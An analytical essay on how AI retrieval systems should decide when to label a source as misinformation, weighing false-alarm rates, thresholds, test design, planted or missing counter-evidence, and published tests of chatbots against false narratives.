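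The calculation assumes that models detect natural errors as often as planted ones, and that the false-alarm rate on 96 agreeing sets applies to all sets without a false source. The second assumption matters because real search results often disagree. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* reports that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions get conflicting results from Google. If a quarter of sets disagree for reasons other than a false source, and Gemini's false-alarm rate on them is 12%, its precision at the lower base rate would fall from 16% to 10%.

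The main test is somewhat reassuring on this point. In that test, Jev 1.13 wrongly applied the label to 52 of the 402 sets of every other type, a false-alarm rate of 13%, compared with 17.7% on agreeing sets. This may be because the agreeing sets all ask for a specific fact, while many of the others are about contested topics, where a model has less reason to call anything an error. The precision implied by the main test, about 5% for Jev and 14–25% for Gemini, is also close to the calculated 4% and 16%.

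Sampling error is a more serious limitation. Gemini's false-alarm rate comes from three mistakes in 96 sets, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 9%. That uncertainty alone would put its precision at the lower base rate between 6% and almost 50%. Elephant-1 had no false alarms, so its measured precision is perfect, but its true false-alarm rate could easily be 3%. Its precision would then be about 4%, because it caught only 11.5% of the planted errors.

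### Which way to move the threshold

The decision models often gave the misinformation label a noticeably higher probability in the altered sets without making it their top answer. The AUROC column measures this as the earlier ROC-AUC scores did, but on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would score 0.5. Ten of the 11 models scored at least 0.75. Khatri and colleagues therefore suggest using the label whenever its probability passes a lower threshold, chosen on development data, which would recover some of the missed cases.

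A low threshold would find most false sources, but it would also make a smaller share of the labels correct. Suppose the probabilities for altered and unaltered sets follow two bell curves of equal width, with the best AUROC in the table, 0.86. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of false sources would also wrongly flag 25% of unaltered sets. At the CONFLICTS base rate, only 3% of the labels would be correct. A threshold high enough to wrongly flag only one unaltered set in 1,000 would raise precision to 39% but catch only 6% of false sources. No threshold on this score would both catch most false sources and make most of the labels correct.

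A threshold chosen to maximise the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate would produce far too many misinformation labels, because that measure ignores how rare false sources are. Khatri and colleagues use it to compare models, and Jev 1.13 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tie at 0.49. But at the CONFLICTS base rate, Gemini's labels would be correct four times as often as Jev's.

A designer can resolve this tension by using the low threshold to decide which sets the system examines more closely, for example by retrieving more of each page and searching for a correction or primary record. The system would apply the label only if it then found proof. In the illustration, about a quarter of all sets would get this closer examination, which is practical if the first check uses a decision model. A mistake at that stage would waste some computation but would not label a source as misinformation.

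Khatri and colleagues tested a related design, in which a decision model labels every query and sends the quarter it is least confident about to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For eight of the 11 decision models, the combination was statistically tied with Gemini alone at 25–37% of the cost. But this design leaves confident misinformation labels unchecked, so the system should send every proposed misinformation label to the second model, however confident the decision model is.

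Precision at the lower base rate would be 41% if Gemini had to confirm each misinformation label from Jev 1.13 and the two models made independent errors. Their errors are probably not independent. Khatri and colleagues cite research in which decision models, used as judges, shared the most confident errors of ordinary language models. Asking a second model to confirm a label is therefore a weaker check than asking for evidence.

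### A test plan

A new system needs constructed sets to measure its hit rate and real ones to measure its precision. Constructed sets also let the designer control what the documents prove. Yang and colleagues attach an accuracy label to each piece of evidence, and a test of the retrieved-evidence rule needs another to record whether the set itself contains proof. These numbers would be a reasonable start:

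| Test sets | Number | Correct label | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false claim, with proof in the set | 200 | Misinformation | Hit rate, to within about 7 points |
| The same sets with the proof removed | 200 | Unresolved | Whether the label depends on the evidence |
| No false source: 300 each of agreeing, complementary, contested and outdated | 1,200 | The label for each type | False-alarm rate for each type |
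| A recent change that contradicts the model's memory | 200 | Outdated information | Whether the model rejects updates |
| Real queries on which the system used the misinformation label | 100 labels | Decided by reviewers | Precision |

The false-alarm tests need the most sets because the rate has to be very low. If a system makes no false accusations in *n* sets, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so 300 clean sets can show a rate below 1%. Showing that a system meets the limit of one in 1,600 would take almost 5,000 clean sets without a false accusation.

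Checking real labels measures precision more directly and doesn't require an estimate of the base rate. If reviewers confirm 90 of 100 labels, the true precision is probably between 82% and 95%. With Gemini's rates and the base rate in CONFLICTS, the system would need about 2,700 queries to produce 100 misinformation labels. A system with the same hit rate whose labels were right 90% of the time would need about 16,000, because it would use the label much less often. This check can't find the false sources that the system missed, so the constructed sets are still necessary.

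Two people should judge each real case independently and without seeing the system's label, and a third should settle disagreements. They should record separately whether a claim is false and whether the retrieved documents show that it is false, so that a lucky guess from memory doesn't count as a success.

People should also judge the final answers, at least for misinformation. In the evaluation by Mishra and colleagues, a panel of language models agreed with human reviewers on only 58% of judgements about whether an answer handled misinformation properly, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 86%.

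The outdated sets should include pages with no obvious signs of age. When Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date, no model's accuracy changed significantly. They conclude that models recognise old pages from their content, including words such as "former". Models may therefore be especially likely to wrongly label a page as misinformation when it presents an old figure as current.

The designer should also rerun each set with the documents in a different order. In the tests by Khatri and colleagues, reordering changed between 5% and 42% of the decision models' labels and 9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Some of these changes are random, since repeating an identical request changed 3% of Gemini's labels. But the order of search results is never evidence that a claim is false, so an accusation that disappears when the order changes should become "unresolved".

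The sets used to choose a threshold must be separate from those used to report results. CONFLICTS is too small to provide both, since only one of the 52 queries that Khatri and colleagues set aside for choosing settings was a misinformation case. Another 100 constructed sets with proof and 1,000 clean ones would be a workable minimum for choosing a first threshold.

Finally, the designer should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, which may happen without notice. Khatri and colleagues reran Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 458 queries and measured 60.7% accuracy, whereas Cattan and colleagues had reported 65.3%. The provider may have changed the model, or the two groups may have formatted the search results differently. A drop of that size in overall accuracy might not matter much, but a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% would produce ten times as many false accusations while hardly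 affecting overall accuracy.

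## When the retrieved set is itself wrong or silent

The strongest objection to the retrieved-evidence rule is that it forbids the correct label when every retrieved document repeats the same false claim, or when the search returns only one document and that document is false. The five labels make this problem worse. Documents that all give the same answer count as "no conflict", for which the expected response is a direct answer with no hedging. A system that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore state the falsehood as fact and cite several sources for it, even if the model had learned the truth in training.

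But the rule restricts only accusations, so a system doesn't have to endorse whatever it retrieves. It can still give a useful warning without accusing anyone, such as "two blogs report this, but neither names a source." How well such a warning protects the reader depends on why the retrieved set is wrong.

### Late, outnumbered and planted evidence

Sometimes nobody has published counter-evidence yet. NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 AI models on false claims that spread that June, and 40% of the responses either contained a false claim or gave no real answer. It attributed this to reliable information being scarce or late. Under the rule, a system cannot call such a story false, but it can report who is making the claim and that it found no confirmation. The damage is temporary as long as the system searches again the next time someone asks.

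In other sets, some pages are true but more are false. The rule handles these sets better than the objection suggests, because it requires proof rather than a majority. Three false pages are not enough to get one true page labelled misinformation. If the true page contains a primary record, the system can label the majority's claim misinformation. If it contains only a rival claim, the verdict is "unresolved", and the reader at least sees the true answer alongside the false one. A system that counted pages would give the false answer, even if the false pages had copied one another.

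Someone may also have published the false documents so that search engines and AI systems would pick them up. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim.

Planted pages are the most dangerous case for the rule. When counter-evidence is late or outnumbered, the usual error is failing to label a falsehood. Planted pages can also include false proof, such as a forged record, which might lead a system that follows the rule to label a true claim misinformation. To detect this, the system needs to know where the documents came from, which the documents may not show.

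### How fact-checkers refute claims without counter-evidence

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022; NLP is natural language processing) is the founding analysis of this problem. Its main example is a false claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might mean killing 500,000 sharks. Before fact-checkers investigated, there was probably no document stating that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one. Test datasets often contain much easier claims, such as "Telemundo is an English-language television network", which any page about the Spanish-language company refutes.

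The fact-checkers refuted the shark claim by finding out why people believed it. The claim depended on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checking articles on 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25, mostly because checking them meant examining images or identifying scams, and sorted the other 75 by how the fact-checkers had refuted them. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the retrieved-evidence rule to each method.

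| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Could a retrieved set supply this? |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's own source or reasoning does not support it | 35 | Only if the set shows what the claimant relied on |
| Other evidence makes the claim impossible | 20 | Yes |
| The claim comes from a non-credible source, such as satire | 14 | Only if the set shows where the claim came from |
| No trusted evidence supports the claim | 5 | No, because silence is not proof |
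| Expert statements alone | 1 | If the set quotes them |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the refutation needed what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence is what the claimant relied on or refers to the same thing. For example, the false claim that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation doesn't mention spying, so it is no use as counter-evidence to a reader who doesn't know that the claim came from it. A system that searches only for the words of the claim therefore can't identify the legislation as relevant unless it already has information that the claim distorts it.

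Read strictly, the rule would have allowed the misinformation label for only about a quarter of these claims. That probably understates what a good system could do, because a page that spreads a claim often names its source. If the page cites the tax legislation and the system also fetches the legislation, the retrieved set shows that the page relied on the legislation and misreported it. Following the citations in retrieved pages is therefore one of the more useful features to add.

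Some of the fact-checkers' verdicts also go further than their evidence. They rejected a claim that 55% of women in Morocco, and 90% of rural women there, are illiterate, because the claim relied on a decade-old document and no comparable statistics existed. In Pollock's terms, this undercuts the claim without rebutting it, since the figures could still be roughly right. Under the rule, the system would call the claim unsupported.

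### Sufficient and unleaked evidence

Glockner and colleagues set two requirements for evidence in a realistic test of fact-checking. It must be sufficient, meaning that a human reader would accept it as justifying the verdict. It must also be unleaked, meaning that it contains no information that only came into existence after someone had checked the claim. A fact-checking article gives away the verdict, and none will exist yet for a new false claim.

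They surveyed 16 datasets. Six contained no real misinformation, because researchers or players of a game had written the false claims, or researchers had adapted them from search queries. None of the ten with real misinformation met both requirements:

- Two had sufficient evidence that was leaked.
- Five had unleaked evidence that was insufficient.
- Three failed on both counts.

The researchers looked more closely at MultiFC, a dataset whose builders used Google to find evidence about each claim. Automatic checks found leaked evidence for 70% of its 16,244 false claims. The researchers then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining false claims. Only 15 had unleaked evidence against them, while 40 had evidence in their favour, which was itself misinformation in 35 cases. For these 100 claims, the search returned misinformation supporting the claim more than twice as often as independent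 evidence against it.

An early language model trained on this data relied heavily on the leaks. On PolitiFact claims, it scored 59.3 out of 100 when the evidence included a leak and 25.9 when the checks found none.

When the system is in use, a published fact-check returned by a search is legitimate evidence under the rule, and often the best available. In testing, though, such leaks are a problem because the score then overstates how well the system will handle a claim that nobody has checked.

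### What later datasets changed

Later datasets dealt with the leaks in the documents, but language models had by then become another source of leaks. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, credit AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with addressing both insufficient evidence and evidence published after the claim. But the newest claim in the part they used dates from October 2020. Any current model's training data covers these events and may include the fact-checks.

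Testing models on claims from after their knowledge cutoff may not fully prevent them from relying on memory. He and colleagues collected 901 claims published in the last three months of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each one from memory. They then compared the evidence in these articles with the evidence human fact-checkers had used. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely enough for 17–29% of the claims to count as potentially contaminated, meaning that the model could perhaps check them without searching.

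Some of this may come from ordinary training on recent text, because two of the six models have no published cutoff. But new claims are often about old facts. One claim was about a law that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986.

With web search, all six models scored higher on the contaminated claims than on the rest, by up to 11 points of F1. He and colleagues also built a set of 154 claims that none of the models appeared able to check from memory. The most accurate model was right on 63.6% of them, while calling every claim false would have been right on 68.2%, since 105 were false. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that searching for evidence on new claims is still much harder than older benchmarks implied.

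### Models with misleading documents

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides what looks like the best evidence for trusting a model's memory over retrieved documents. Its dataset, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, about half of them true according to PolitiFact. The documents are 16,331 Reddit posts and discussions that Google returned for these claims. When the retrieved documents were misleading, every system the researchers tested did worse than it had with no documents.

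This may exaggerate the value of memory, for two reasons. First, a language model sorted the documents, and a document counted as misleading if it pushed that model towards the wrong verdict, so some of the drop in performance is built into the test. Second, the claims are old and well known, so the models may have learned PolitiFact's verdicts in training. That would improve their scores when they had no documents but wouldn't help with a new claim.

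A document can be misleading without containing anything false. RAGuard pairs a true claim about insulin for Medicare beneficiaries with a post titled "My dad is spending $700/mo on insulin". The post may be entirely accurate. A system would go wrong only if it treated one family's costs as refuting a claim about a national programme, and the rule already forbids that because the post doesn't contradict the claim.

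In this dataset, the retrieved documents are more often silent than misleading. Only 36% of the claims have a document that helps a model reach the correct verdict, and 30% have a misleading one, so at least 34% have neither. For those claims, a model following the rule can only answer "not enough information", even if it remembers the correct verdict.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested a more difficult mixture in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. Their dataset, RAMDocs, combines questions that have several valid answers with documents that contain misinformation or are irrelevant. With ordinary retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B got only 32.6% of the questions exactly right.

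The same researchers proposed MADAM-RAG, in which a separate copy of the model answers from each document. The copies debate their answers for several rounds, and another model combines the results, keeping all the valid answers and dropping the misinformation. On an existing test of resistance to misinformation, MADAM-RAG improved Llama's accuracy by up to 15.8 points over other retrieval methods.

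MADAM-RAG still had trouble when false documents outnumbered true ones, which is when help is most needed. Debate between copies of the model can expose a weak argument, but it can't supply evidence missing from all the documents. If the copies reject a false document because they remember the truth, the method also depends on the model's memory in a way that isn't disclosed.

### Two tests of chatbots in August 2026

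Huo reports a test of commercial chatbots by NPR and NewsGuard, with results published in August 2026. Researchers took 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access and to four search engines in mid-July.

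The chatbots clearly debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed outright, meaning that nothing in the answer challenged the story. A first page of search results counted as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood, which happened on 18 of 120 pages (15%).

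That 15% is a rough estimate of how often a search on such a topic returns an entirely wrong set. The chatbots failed less than half as often, but the test can't show whether they searched better, judged the sources better or relied on their training. It also covers only 15 narratives, so the percentages are imprecise.

AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the links did. Bing's summaries failed on most of the questions for which they appeared, and Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers were grounded in search results. Summarising bad search results faithfully could explain these failures, as the objection to the rule would predict. But Google's summaries mostly got the stories right, so a system that summarises search results doesn't have to repeat their errors.

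Full Fact's test is less encouraging. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing the fact-check and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so there is no error rate to compare with NPR's.

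Most of the errors were missed falsehoods. For example, three models accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair plane window as real. But the models also rejected things that were true. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani and then denied that he was the mayor of New York. Outdated memory would produce that mistake, but Full Fact did not establish the cause.

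Several differences between the tests could explain why they point in different directions:

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | NewsGuard had already written its fact-checks | First question asked just before Full Fact published |
| Material | Stories described in words | Many images and videos, supplied as links |
| Access | Ordinary chatbots, with web search | Developer connections, including some older models |

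Google objected that Full Fact's set-up was not representative, and said Gemini consistently debunked the claims when Google retested them on the Gemini website. OpenAI made a similar point about access and the links.

Timing probably matters too. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on false narratives with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others. So published counter-evidence helps, as Full Fact also found when models corrected themselves by citing its articles. But a strict version of the rule would give up some of the correct rejections of unchecked narratives. Because all the narratives were false, the research doesn't show how many true reports the models would have rejected in the same way.

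Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false information in NewsGuard's audit rose from 18% to 35% in a year. Over the same period, the chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer. Either change could have caused the increase, which is a reason to let a chatbot decline to answer when its search finds no good sources.

### Comparing the remedies

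Two stories from the dataset of He and colleagues can be used to compare the possible remedies. One falsely claims that Barron Trump, the US president's 19-year-old son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The other is a true story, reported by the BBC, that the English town of Scarborough cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks in 2022 so that a walrus could sleep.

Suppose a model's training ended before either story appeared, and a search returns two unsourced pages repeating each one. The documents support both stories, but both seem unlikely given what the model learned in training. Under the rule, neither story gets the misinformation label, which is correct for the walrus story but wrong for the one about the Senate run.

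| Remedy | False Senate story | True walrus report |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule and search again | Labelled false if the search finds proof | Confirmed if the search finds the BBC's report |
| Let doubt trigger a search or a caution | Given as unconfirmed if no proof turns up | Given as unconfirmed if no confirmation turns up |
| Weigh memory against documents | Probably rejected | Probably rejected |
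| Allow memory for settled facts | Partly refuted | Unaffected |

**Searching again** removes errors caused when the first search missed available evidence. The second search should look for the claim's origin as well as its wording. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Searching the magazine's website would have been a good way to check the attribution.

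Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher whom Huo quotes, finds that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. But another search can also bring in more planted pages, and it doesn't help with a claim that nobody has addressed. A system that stops only when the results agree with its memory would also keep searching until it found evidence against the walrus. The designer should set the number of searches in advance and have the system look for evidence on both sides.

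**Letting doubt trigger a search or a caution** uses the model's memory to decide what to examine, but never to justify the label. This prevents the system from repeating the Senate story with full confidence. It also brings back some needless caution, since the system may describe the walrus report as unconfirmed, but that error is much less serious than calling the report false.

An invented example shows how much cheaper. Suppose that a model doubts 100 stories, of which 60 are false and 40 true. Take the earlier costs of 9 for a false accusation, 3 for a missed falsehood and 0.6 for an open verdict. The total costs are:

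- 360 if the system labels all 100 as misinformation, because it makes 40 false accusations
- 180 if it accepts all 100, because it misses 60 falsehoods
- 60 if it gives all 100 as unconfirmed
- 18 if a further search correctly settles 70 and it gives the other 30 as unconfirmed

The last figure leaves out the effort of searching and is calculated on the assumption that the search never misleads the system, which is optimistic if someone has planted documents. Labelling from memory is still the worst option here, even though the model's doubts are right more often than not.

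The caution has to describe the evidence, for example "only two pages report this, and neither names a source". It should also come first. Meta AI warned that it could not confirm the story about the soldiers, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer, and Wack doubted that a warning so far down helped much.

*Rethinking All Evidence* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes CARE-RAG, a system that **weighs a model's memory against the retrieved documents**. The model first writes out what it knows about the question, including different answers it might give. Separately, the system removes irrelevant or misleading material from the documents. A small model trained for the purpose then compares the two and summarises where they conflict, and the system uses the result to answer the question. The paper reports better answers than ordinary retrieval methods, especially when the documents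 are noisy or conflicting.

This can stop a bad document from overriding a correct belief, so it catches some falsehoods that would otherwise be missed. But it also goes back to rejecting true news, such as the capture of Maduro. In both the Senate story and the walrus story, the documents support the claim and memory counts against it, so a method that rejects the first will probably reject the second too.

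A model's memory also deserves less weight on difficult claims than its fluent answers suggest. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on built-in knowledge scored only about 0.1–0.3 out of 1 on F1 in tests. A design like CARE-RAG may be sensible for choosing which answer to put first, but it does not prove that a source is false.

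The most tempting exception is to let the model use its memory for settled facts, because some facts don't change. Senators must be at least 30, and Barron Trump was born in March 2006, so he would be 22 at the end of 2028. The model can work out without a document that he would be too young to be a senator, but its knowledge of law and arithmetic isn't evidence against the walrus.

But these facts show only that he could not serve in the Senate. The claim was that he had announced a campaign, and people can announce campaigns for offices they are ineligible to hold. A settled fact often refutes a claim slightly different from the one in the document, and a model that reaches a verdict too quickly may miss the difference.

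The exception for settled facts also tends to grow to include facts that can change. Another claim in the dataset was that UK residents over 60 can get a free lifetime exemption from paying for a television licence. A model may remember that the relevant age is 75 and treat this as settled, although the policy could change next year. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which reports on ten weeks of daily questions to leading chatbots, found that they sometimes gave outdated information as current and applied one UK nation's rules to all four. A model that decides for itself which facts are settled will therefore make some false accusations of misinformation with great confidence.

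A designer can avoid this by writing down the settled facts, with a source and date for each, and having someone keep the list up to date. The system can then add the relevant entries to the retrieved set and quote them like any other document. It no longer needs an exception, because the evidence no longer comes from the model's memory.
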